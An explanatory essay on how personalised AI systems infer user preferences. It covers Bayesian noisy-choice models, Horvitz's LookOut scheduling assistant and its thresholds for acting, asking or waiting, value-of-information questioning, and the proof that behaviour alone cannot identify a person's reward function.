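# How personalised AI systems infer what a user wants, and when they should not

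## What it means to infer a preference, and what a default is

Personalised AI systems adjust what they do to the person using them. A music service orders songs differently for each listener, a robot arm changes its path after its owner pushes it aside, and a chatbot with a memory chooses examples based on something the user mentioned last month. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the US policy organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, counts any change to a system's functions, interface or content as personalisation if it is based on information about individual users or groups. As early as 1999, an assistant called LookOut read incoming e-mail and guessed whether the reader wanted to schedule a meeting. These systems have no direct access to what a person wants, so they must infer it from what the person says and does.

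Suppose a woman asks an assistant where to eat tonight. If her settings include "I am vegetarian" and the assistant lists vegetarian restaurants, it is using a stated preference, which is what a person says they want in an instruction, a setting or a survey. If she has never mentioned food but has booked Thai restaurants four times this spring, economists would call a taste for Thai food her revealed preference, meaning the preference her choices supposedly show. An inferred preference is a system's conclusion about what a person wants that goes beyond what the person said. Concluding from the bookings that she likes Thai food is already an inference, and concluding that she likes spicy food and suggesting a Sichuan restaurant goes further. If the assistant uses no inference about her and returns the best-reviewed restaurants in town, it is following its default. It could also ask her what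 she wants, which researchers call elicitation.

Stated preferences need some interpretation too. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several. Anthropic wants the model to attend to the immediate request, the goal behind it, and background standards the user wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. It also wants the model to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

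Users increasingly leave the system to infer what they want. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) reports that users named the action they wanted in 62.9% of task requests to chatbots in 2023 and 48.0% in 2025. Some of the other requests are follow-ups such as "Try again", which make sense only in the context of the earlier conversation.

### A default is somebody's choice

A developer decided that "best" would mean best-reviewed, when it could have meant cheapest or nearest, and that decision applies to every user who gives no instruction. Some companies write such decisions down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, instructs them to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" wants, and to skip trivial questions. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's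 "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Dozens of OpenAI staff have contributed text to the Model Spec, and a cross-departmental group approves the final wording.

OpenAI also ranks its defaults by how easily evidence about a user may override them. Contextual cues or the user's history can change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity. An assistant that follows this ranking may infer from past chats that a user likes blunt answers, but it may not infer that they want less truthful or objective ones.

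Other defaults were not chosen by anyone. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, put 60 questions about matters such as unemployment insurance to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. The questions named no country, and each was asked in both English and Mandarin Chinese. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of replies to the English questions applied US rules, and 53.3% of replies to the Chinese questions applied China's. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could therefore get the wrong country's rules. The comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because translation changes the wording and providers may add hidden instructions, but it does reflect what users encounter. This is arguably an inference rather than a default, with the language of the question used to guess the country. The user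 cannot tell which it is from the answer, so Wang and Suresh want the system to ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers.

Some unwritten defaults look like accidents of training. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that the model Fable never answered "cerulean" when asked for a colour in ordinary chat, but always did when asked to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format.

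Defaults also make it harder to infer what users want. People tend to keep whatever option is pre-selected, so leaving a setting unchanged is only weak evidence that someone likes it.

### What systems learn from, and where they put it

Evidence of what a user wants includes instructions, star ratings, choices between two answers, clicks, corrections and the record of past chats. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat much of this evidence in the same way, as choices. To interpret a choice, they need the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into something the system could do. Their formalism comes from robotics, where the options are often unstated. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch could have let it carry on, and so has ranked stopping above finishing the task.

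| Evidence | What the person did | What the person could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked one of two behaviours | Picked the other |
| Demonstration | Performed the task one way | Performed it any other way |
| Correction | Pushed the robot in one direction | Pushed it in another, or by a different amount |
| Instruction | Used one description | Used any other description |
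| Switching off | Pressed the button | Let the robot continue |

Mistakes arise in the right-hand column. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the system has to assume what the alternatives were, it may assume the wrong ones and then infer the wrong preference. A click, for example, shows a preference only relative to whatever else was on the screen.

The simplest way to personalise a language model is to put facts about the user into its prompt, the text it receives. The user may type them ("near Wicker Park"), or the product may add them automatically from a settings page or from earlier in the conversation. With retrieval, the system saves facts or summaries outside the model, later searches them for entries close in meaning to the new request, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Chatbot memory products broadly work this way. A user's profile is the stored record of facts and preferences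 about them. Training changes the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of the answers a person or group favours.

Each route has its own weakness. A prompt has limited room, so a long history has to be summarised, which loses detail. Retrieval depends on how well the search finds relevant text. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), training on one person takes more data than most users supply, risks fitting their quirks too closely and costs more to run. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences, which is sensible so long as the system can tell which preferences are stable. Training also makes a preference harder to remove, because it spreads the preference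 through the model's weights instead of storing it as a line of text that the user can delete. Sampson and Bogen see a similar problem in systems that compress a user's behaviour into a long string of numbers, because even the developer may struggle to tell which traits the numbers capture.

### From one choice to a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In words: how strongly to believe a description of someone, after seeing them do something, depends on how plausible the description was beforehand and on how likely it made the thing they did. In symbols, with θ for a possible description of the person's preferences and c for the choice observed,

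$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(c)}$$

P(θ) is the prior, the belief before the choice, and P(θ | c) is the posterior, the belief after it. The denominator is the overall probability of the choice across every description the system considers.

The rule needs a model of how people choose, and people do not always choose what they like best. They misclick, hurry, or fancy a change. The noisy-choice model, also known as the Boltzmann or softmax model, makes the probability of an option rise with the exponential of its value:

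$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, v_\theta(c'))}$$

v is the value that a person with preferences θ puts on an option, and the sum runs over all the available options. Robotics researchers call the function that assigns these values a reward function. Chatbot developers use a related function, the reward model, which they train on many people's comparisons to predict how much a person would like a given answer. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the options they value more. At β = 0 they pick at random. In the limit of infinite β they always pick the best option, so each choice rules out any preferences under which another option would have been better. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the distribution that makes the fewest assumptions about someone who settles for options that are, on average, close enough to the best.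 Researchers still commonly use it, for example in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

The woman from the dinner example is choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pizza restaurant. Either she prefers Thai food (value 1 for Thai, 0 for pizza) or she prefers pizza (the reverse). She picks the Thai restaurant.

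| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Thai-lover picks Thai | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a pizza-lover picks Thai | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Belief that she prefers Thai, from a prior of 50% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Belief that she prefers Thai, from a prior of 10% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The same dinner can support a mild guess or near-certainty, depending on the value of β the system assumes. Each Thai choice multiplies the odds by exp(β), so three dinners at β = 1 provide exactly as much evidence as one at β = 3. The bottom row shows the effect of the prior. If the system starts by assuming that only one user in ten prefers Thai food, it still rates pizza as the more likely preference after a single noisy choice of Thai. "Assume the average user" is a prior of this kind, and it takes more evidence to overcome when a user has unusual tastes.

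Circumstances affect the inference by changing which options a person has and how much effort each takes. If the pizza place was closed, both kinds of diner would have ended up at the Thai one, so the choice carries no information and the belief stays at 50%. If the pizza place was open but a long walk away, and the walk makes it worth one unit less to her, the belief at β = 1 rises only to 64%. Alan Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* shows how the options can also make a choice more informative. Rue takes a peach, an apple and an orange over a single banana. Jules takes a single peach over an apple, an orange and a banana. Someone who likes all fruit equally would choose as Rue did 88% of the time and as Jules did 12% of the time. For someone who likes peaches four times as much as other fruit, the figures are 99% and 73%. Jules's choice is much better evidence of which description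 fits, because she gave up three fruits for one.

A user may also have no fixed preference between two actions, according to *Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants. A system that can only describe a diner as preferring Thai or preferring pizza will mistake an indifferent diner's chance run of Thai orders for a preference.

A system's belief about what a user wants is separate from what the system does with that belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines language models that recommend one of three flights in each round, then see which one the user liked best. The paper separately tests the models' beliefs about the user, the policy that turns those beliefs into probabilities over flights, and the flight they recommend. The separation matters because a system can recommend the right flight based on a mistaken belief,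 and will then go wrong when the options change. A further question is how sure a system should be before it acts or asks, and LookOut's designer gave an early answer.

### Where a system can hold back, and why

Withholding inference means declining to form, store or act on a conclusion about a user. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember, a user asks for lower-glycaemic snacks and mentions that a doctor has put her mother on metformin. A perceptive reader could infer that diabetes runs on the mother's side of the family. An assistant could suggest the snacks without concluding anything about the family. It could draw the conclusion for this one answer but keep it out of the user's profile. Or it could store the conclusion but not use it when the same user wants a restaurant for a work dinner.

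*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between generating an inference, retaining it and transmitting it to others. It also separates inference from memory. The user supplied the fact that the mother takes metformin, and a stored copy of that fact is a memory. The family history is a claim the system inferred. Deleting that claim does little if the fact remains, since the system can infer it again.

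The team built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, and the users then rated 215 of these inferences. They judged 77% accurate, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The participants were few, mostly young and at ease with AI, and the tool's inferences may not match those ChatGPT itself makes, so the reasons participants gave are more informative than the percentages.

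An inferred preference can rest on too little evidence. One study participant, whose single request a tool had described as an ongoing habit, wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI evaluators can spot misuse of personal information, includes a parent who once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas and now says that money is no concern for a child's birthday. A system that plans a low-budget party has treated one decision as a lasting trait. It can avoid this mistake by gathering more observations or asking the user.

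More observations do not correct evidence that comes from another context. One of the 18 users had brainstormed for a course called acting for business, and the tool listed acting among the user's interests. Another had pasted in a job description, and the tool recorded a detail of the job as a fact about the applicant. Twenty more chats about the course would only have reinforced the mistaken inference. The same problem arises after a context shift, when the evidence was sound but the user's situation, task or audience has since changed. Over-personalisation is the corresponding error in use, where a system applies a preference even though the task, the recipient or the user's present aim rules it out. In another *PersEvalBench* case, a user who refuses to see tribute bands is choosing a restaurant for a parents' anniversary, and the assistant recommends the "original" branch because of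 the user's rule about concerts. *Vision* proposes letting users attach limits to what a system has learned, such as "only when I am alone".

Some inferences are correct but unwelcome. Fifteen of the 215 were, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity. Better evidence makes this problem worse, because people object to the system having the information or revealing that it has it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. Comfort also depends on who uses the inference. Monteiro and colleagues found average comfort of 3.75 out of 5 with the chatbot's provider using an inference to improve later conversations, and 2.34 with outside tools acting on it.

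Declining to infer a preference has a drawback, since the system must still answer the request and something else will shape the answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Many of the models were strongly susceptible to nudges when they had no information about the user, but an explicit user profile suppressed the effect.

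## LookOut: a scheduling assistant that acts, asks or waits

LookOut was an add-on to Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail and calendar program. Whenever its user opened a message, it estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing. Its designer, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, thought the choice should depend on the expected benefits and drawbacks for the user. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he complained that automated assistants guessed poorly at people's goals and acted at the wrong moments. Microsoft's page for the paper describes a 1998 television commercial in which he demonstrates LookOut, but the system never shipped, according to Mutlu's university lecture *AI as Design Material*.

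### From a message to a probability

In an example from Horvitz's patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action* (2003), Bob writes "How about lunch on Thursday?" and the system enters "Lunch with Bob" in the user's calendar for noon on Thursday. A classifier first estimates whether the user wants her calendar. A parser then works out the date and time from the message.

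The classifier is a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text when sorting texts into two groups. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Its features include phrases typical of scheduling, such as "let's meet", and the patent also describes using evidence from the message header. A message is more likely to call for an appointment if it is addressed to the user alone rather than to a large group, or if it is about a meeting and comes from the user's manager.

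The parser counts from the date the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message means today. It also uses typical times for breakfast, lunch and dinner.

LookOut infers only what the user wants to do about the message in front of her, which is narrower than inferring someone's taste in food.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the estimated probability that the user wants to schedule something. She either has that goal or does not, and the system either acts or waits, which gives four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. In his notation, u(A, G) is the utility of acting when she has the goal and u(A, ¬G) the utility of acting when she does not, while ¬A stands for waiting. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

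$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Plotted against p, each is a straight line. The lines cross at a probability p\*, where acting and waiting are equally good. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is how much worse an unwanted action is than waiting. The second bracket in the denominator is how much better a wanted action is than waiting. If the two are equal, p\* is 0.5. If the first is four times the second, p\* is 0.8.

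Asking adds a third line. A needless question usually bothers the user less than a needless appointment, but when she does want the appointment, she would rather have it without being asked. The following utilities fit that pattern:

| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the system can only act or wait, p\* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or one half. If it can also ask, the expected utilities are 0.2 + 0.8p for acting, 0.8 − 0.4p for waiting and 0.6 + 0.2p for asking. The system should therefore wait when p is below 1/3, ask when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and act when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, acting and waiting each have an expected utility of 0.6, and asking has an expected utility of 0.7.

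Horvitz expected the utilities to vary with the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in another task, and less of a nuisance on a large screen where it covers nothing important. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. Each row below makes one change to the example:

| Change | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Deep focus: an unwanted action is worth 0, not 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
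| Large screen: an unwanted action is worth 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hurry: waiting when she wants help is worth 0.2, not 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Questions are worth 0.1 less in both cases | never | 0.50 |

When a wrong action would do more harm, the threshold for acting rises and the threshold for asking stays the same, so the system asks about some messages it would otherwise have acted on. Doubt matters most when mistakes are serious, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts the same pattern in the questions people ask each other.

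### What a question costs

In the last row of the table, a small increase in the cost of questions makes asking pointless. LookOut's utility for asking combines the benefit of the answer with the bother of the question, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, separate the two. They define the value of a question q as

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

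V(b) is the expected utility of the best action given the system's current belief b, and b_y is its belief after receiving the answer y. The system asks only if the value of the question exceeds the utility lost by asking it.

In the scheduling example, a truthful yes leads to an appointment worth 1, and a truthful no leads to waiting, worth 0.8. At p = 0.5, the system can expect 0.9 with the answer and 0.6 without it, so the answer is worth 0.3. The utilities for asking are 0.8 and 0.6, each 0.2 lower than the corresponding outcome, which implies that the question itself lowers utility by 0.2, so asking gains 0.1 overall. The answer is worth at most 0.3 at any value of p, so the system should never ask a user for whom a question lowers utility by more than that.

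Horvitz tried to make LookOut's interruptions less disruptive by timing them well. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening their calendars by hand, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with longer messages, up to a limit. It could also fit the delay to an individual user or wait for a fixed time that the user chose. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted help. If the user ignored it, the character waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut estimated that the user probably wanted help.

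LookOut thus treated silence as a no, whereas fall detection on the Apple Watch, one of Mutlu's modern examples, treats it as a reason to act. The watch asks whether the wearer is OK and calls emergency services if there is no response after 60 seconds. The difference makes sense in Horvitz's terms, because ignoring a real fall is far worse than making an unnecessary call.

Many newer assistants ask a question whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold that a developer set by hand. Dong and colleagues object that developers have to retune this threshold whenever the task or the burden of asking changes. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Calculating the value of each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their objection applies to thresholds that a LookOut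 user sets directly and then leaves alone, but not to those that a system computes from utilities, since these change with the stakes.

A question is also less useful when the user can easily correct a mistake. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares asking first with acting and being corrected. When corrections were easy, it often calculated that asking had no advantage. On a household-planning test it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning agents asked less as their reasoning effort rose, so extra reasoning did not by itself make them more careful about what the user meant. Language models played the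 users, so the results do not show how much a real person would mind the questions or the corrections.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on what else needs the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks for one person. If an agent searches for a missing detail itself, she is free to help with the other tasks, but the agent spends time it could have used for other work. If it asks her, it can work on something else until she replies.

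### Doing less, but doing it correctly

LookOut could assign a fairly high probability to the user wanting her calendar and still be unable to identify the day the message referred to. Horvitz's rule for such cases was to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut could not identify a date and time, it showed the day, week or month that best fitted the message, and the user made the appointment herself.

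Suppose that a completed appointment is worth 1 on the right day and 0.2 on the wrong one, and that a view of the correct week is worth 0.7. Completing the appointment is then better only if the system is more than 62.5% sure of the day. Below that, showing the week still saves the user some clicks and doesn't leave her with a wrong entry to remove. The system also doesn't have to ask her which day she wants, because she picks it in the calendar, as she would have done anyway.

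Twenty years later the rule reappeared in Microsoft's advice to designers, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which Horvitz co-wrote. The paper reduced more than 150 recommendations to 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles in Horvitz's earlier paper. Under Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", a system should ask the user or offer less when it is uncertain about the user's goals. For example, a phone keyboard might offer three or four words instead of inserting one.

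Microsoft still publishes the guideline. *Scope services when in doubt* (2021) describes an assistant that is unsure whom to call and asks "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?", because a question can be less of a problem than calling the wrong person. The accompanying *Pattern 10A* (2021) has the same three regions as LookOut. It recommends setting a threshold for asking, not interrupting the user when confidence is high enough, and possibly not offering the feature when confidence is extremely low. It also warns that questions interrupt the user's work. For systems too uncertain to act, *Pattern 10C* (2021) suggests falling back to a simpler method or handing over to a person. *Copilot in Word* follows the guideline when it asks the user to select the relevant file.

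These pages use Horvitz's thresholds but not his method for deriving them, so design teams have to find the right level themselves. *Pattern 10A* applies only if the system can compute its own uncertainty.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a product follows the guideline. Amershi and colleagues had 49 practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 products. The practitioners reported no examples of Guideline 10 in the two social networks, and one said that judging it required long use and perhaps some knowledge of the hidden mechanisms. Someone who sees a short list of suggestions can't tell from the list whether the system is in doubt or always offers a short list. The team had earlier dropped a rule to "be especially conservative in the beginning", after its own evaluators could not identify any use of it in the products they inspected.

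### What the thresholds take for granted

The thresholds work well only if the probabilities the system compares with them are calibrated, meaning that the user wants to schedule something for about 70% of the messages scored at 70%. Horvitz chose a classifier that outputs probabilities, but he reports no figures for its accuracy or calibration.

LookOut's scores may be too high for a real inbox. Half of its training messages called for a calendar, while the share in a real inbox might be one in ten. If the classifier's scores reflect the training mix, then by Bayes' rule a score of 70% corresponds to a true probability of about 21%. LookOut would then make an appointment when, by the reasoning in the worked example, it should wait.

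Horvitz's remedy is for LookOut to keep learning from the user. If she opens her calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut saves the message as relevant, and it retrains on a schedule she chooses. This can correct the mix, but it assumes that her behaviour labels messages reliably. If she reads an invitation on her way out and books it that evening, LookOut may record it as irrelevant. LookOut also adapts slowly to a context shift. If she hires a secretary to keep her diary, her incoming mail looks the same as before, and LookOut will go on offering appointments until the new examples outweigh the old ones.

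The utilities are harder to learn. LookOut starts with default values, which the user can replace, or she can set the two thresholds directly. In an example in his patent, Horvitz sets the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.7, so LookOut would ask the user about a message scored at 0.6. A user who dislikes mistakes might raise the upper threshold to 0.9, which implies that avoiding one unwanted appointment is worth nine unnecessary questions. Few people could state that trade-off in advance. Horvitz does not explain how he chose the defaults. He also says that focus, hurry and screen size should change the utilities, but he reports measuring only the effect of message length on timing.

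Later methods have not removed this problem. Dong and colleagues need no hand-tuned threshold, but they set the stakes themselves (1 point for a correctly guessed animal, 10 for a correct diagnosis), along with the penalty for each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalties. A system could try to infer them from behaviour, but it would then need information about how serious a mistake in that inference would be.

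Expected utility also allows a large enough benefit, or a high enough probability, to justify almost any action. If a wrong action means sending a meeting invitation to 20 colleagues, and its utility in the worked example falls to −1, the threshold for acting rises to a probability of 0.89. Above that, the system still sends the invitation without asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's scheme to current AI agents, with separate penalties for interruptions, questions, errors and loss of privacy. It argues that a large benefit cannot outweigh the need for authorisation. It also limits the acceptable chance of a severe loss, which rules out some actions however useful they look.

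Finally, LookOut can only infer goals that its designers included. It distinguishes between wanting the calendar or an appointment and wanting neither. A message that asks "Can we skip lunch on Thursday?" is worded much like an invitation, but the user may want to delete an entry. LookOut could correctly estimate that she wants her calendar and still not detect this. The patent mentions further actions, such as forwarding a message or saving contact details, but a designer has to add each one. As a safeguard, the user can dismiss LookOut's offer, edit the result or open the calendar herself. LookOut does not treat her refusal as a sign that a goal is missing from its list, but researchers later built the idea of checking for missing goals into a robot arm.

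## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

LookOut only had to decide whether its user had one of a few goals that Horvitz had listed. Inverse reinforcement learning starts without such a list and looks for a reward function that would explain a step-by-step record of what someone does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, such as 1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, and the system learns by trial and error what to do. But nobody knows how to write down a reward function for tasks like scrambling an egg.

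The method has worked on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists use a closely related method to predict behaviour in conditions nobody has observed. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax, so one team inferred what car owners wanted from their choices under the high tax and calculated how they would respond to different tax rates.

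### What the observer has to assume

A policy, in this field, is a person's rule for what to do in each situation. A planner is whatever turns the person's wants into that policy, including foresight, habits and biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then π = p(R). The simplest planner is a perfect one, which chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward:

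$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s_t and a_t are the situation and the action at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The noisy-choice model is another planner, which makes occasional random mistakes. An algorithm works backwards from π to R using an assumed planner.

Even with the right planner, more than one reward function usually fits a person's behaviour, so behaviour does not fully identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) already treated this as a central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

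Doubling every reward changes no choice, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities matter only when circumstances change. Suppose a diner always orders the chef's surprise, which is fish half the time and lamb the other half. Her orders show that she likes the dishes on average, but not which one she likes. If the kitchen runs out of lamb, a system that has watched her for years cannot tell whether to order the surprise for her. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that none of the standard planners guarantees a reward function that still recommends the right actions after this kind of change. The system could find out what she likes by watching what she orders on nights when only one of the dishes is available.

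### Three explanations that fit everything

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows neither a person's reward function nor their planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. They show that the observer cannot work out the reward function from behaviour alone, even with complete knowledge of the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. This is because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

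Suppose Tom buys a croissant at the station on workdays and eats porridge at home at weekends. His friends think he prefers porridge but gives in to temptation when he passes the bakery. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three other explanations.

In the first, Tom wants nothing. His reward function gives 0 to every action, and his planner selects croissants on workdays and porridge at weekends, whatever the reward function is.

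In the second, Tom is perfectly greedy, meaning that his planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in a given situation and 0 to everything else. On a Tuesday the croissant scores 1 and porridge scores 0, and on a Saturday the scores are reversed. The planner therefore always chooses what Tom actually does.

The third explanation reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, so Tom always chooses the breakfast he dislikes. On a Tuesday, the croissant scores −1 and porridge 0, and he eats the croissant because the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

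| Explanation | Tuesday's croissant | Tuesday's porridge | What an assistant should order on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Worth less | Worth more | Porridge |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Croissant |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Anything except a croissant |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Measuring how well an explanation fits can reveal that a robot's list of goals is incomplete, but it cannot separate these four, because they all fit perfectly. Asking Tom what he wants does not solve the problem either, because his answer is also behaviour, and a perverse man would give the answer that serves him worst. Elicitation therefore relies on the mild assumption that people mostly mean what they say, which observation alone could not establish.

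### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, and any pair that fits Tom produces his routine, so no such pair can be much shorter than the routine. Each of the three odd explanations consists of the routine plus a few short instructions, such as "return zero", "take the highest score" or "reverse the sign", so all three are close to the minimum length.

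The friends' explanation needs more detail, because it has to specify how strongly the bakery tempts Tom and which of his other habits are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that counts this effect as an error must also specify how large it is. This part of the case is an argument, not a proof. It relies partly on people's disagreement about what is rational, which suggests that behaviour alone does not settle that question.

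Reversing both signs in the friends' explanation barely lengthens it, so simplicity cannot distinguish a plausible set of wants from its exact opposite. This assumes an ordinary programming language, since someone could design a language in which the friends' explanation was a single character. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not solve this problem. Requiring only a simple reward function does not solve it either, because the simplest possible reward function is that of a man who wants nothing.

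### The cost of choosing wrongly

Regret is the difference between the best result an assistant could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. If π now stands for the assistant's policy, and V is the expected total reward from a starting situation,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

where the star marks the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about systems that receive corrupted rewards:

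$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Observing Tom cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits his behaviour when paired with some planner.

Suppose the assistant orders Tom either a croissant or porridge for breakfast, and each dish could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. The wrong choice could leave him worse off by as much as 2, and an assistant that always orders the same dish risks that full loss. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. This bound describes the worst case, however unlikely that case is.

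### What a small assumption can do

In the restaurant example, at β = 1, one Thai dinner raised the belief that the woman preferred Thai food from 50% to 73%. Suppose the system also allows for perverse diners with β = −1, who choose the food they like less 73% of the time. If it assumes that perverse diners are as common as normal ones, the belief stays at 50%, even after a hundred dinners. The system learns to predict what she will order without learning whether she likes it. If it assumes that one diner in a hundred is perverse, a long run of mostly Thai dinners raises the belief towards 99%, but never past it.

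The theorem still allows useful inference, but it shows that the observer needs assumptions about human error that behaviour cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and describe their result as "no reason for despair". The Google Maps system, for example, could be useful as long as drivers do not regularly take the routes they like least.

People often make such assumptions about each other. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds one of them into an algorithm, which allows for people who overvalue immediate rewards and do not foresee that they will. It divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. In one simulated example, a walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This suggests temptation, because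 someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to another branch nearer the start. In another example, the walker chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, and the algorithm still gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain a walker's route. Those who saw the walker end up in the doughnut shop rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. They had already seen two trips that suggested she liked the café, so they based their judgement on more than that one route.

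Armstrong and Mindermann take this kind of agreement to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, since the proof applies to human observers too. They also cite evidence that this sharing has limits. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and in another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling problem. An assistant that adopts one group's idea of a mistake may misread another group.

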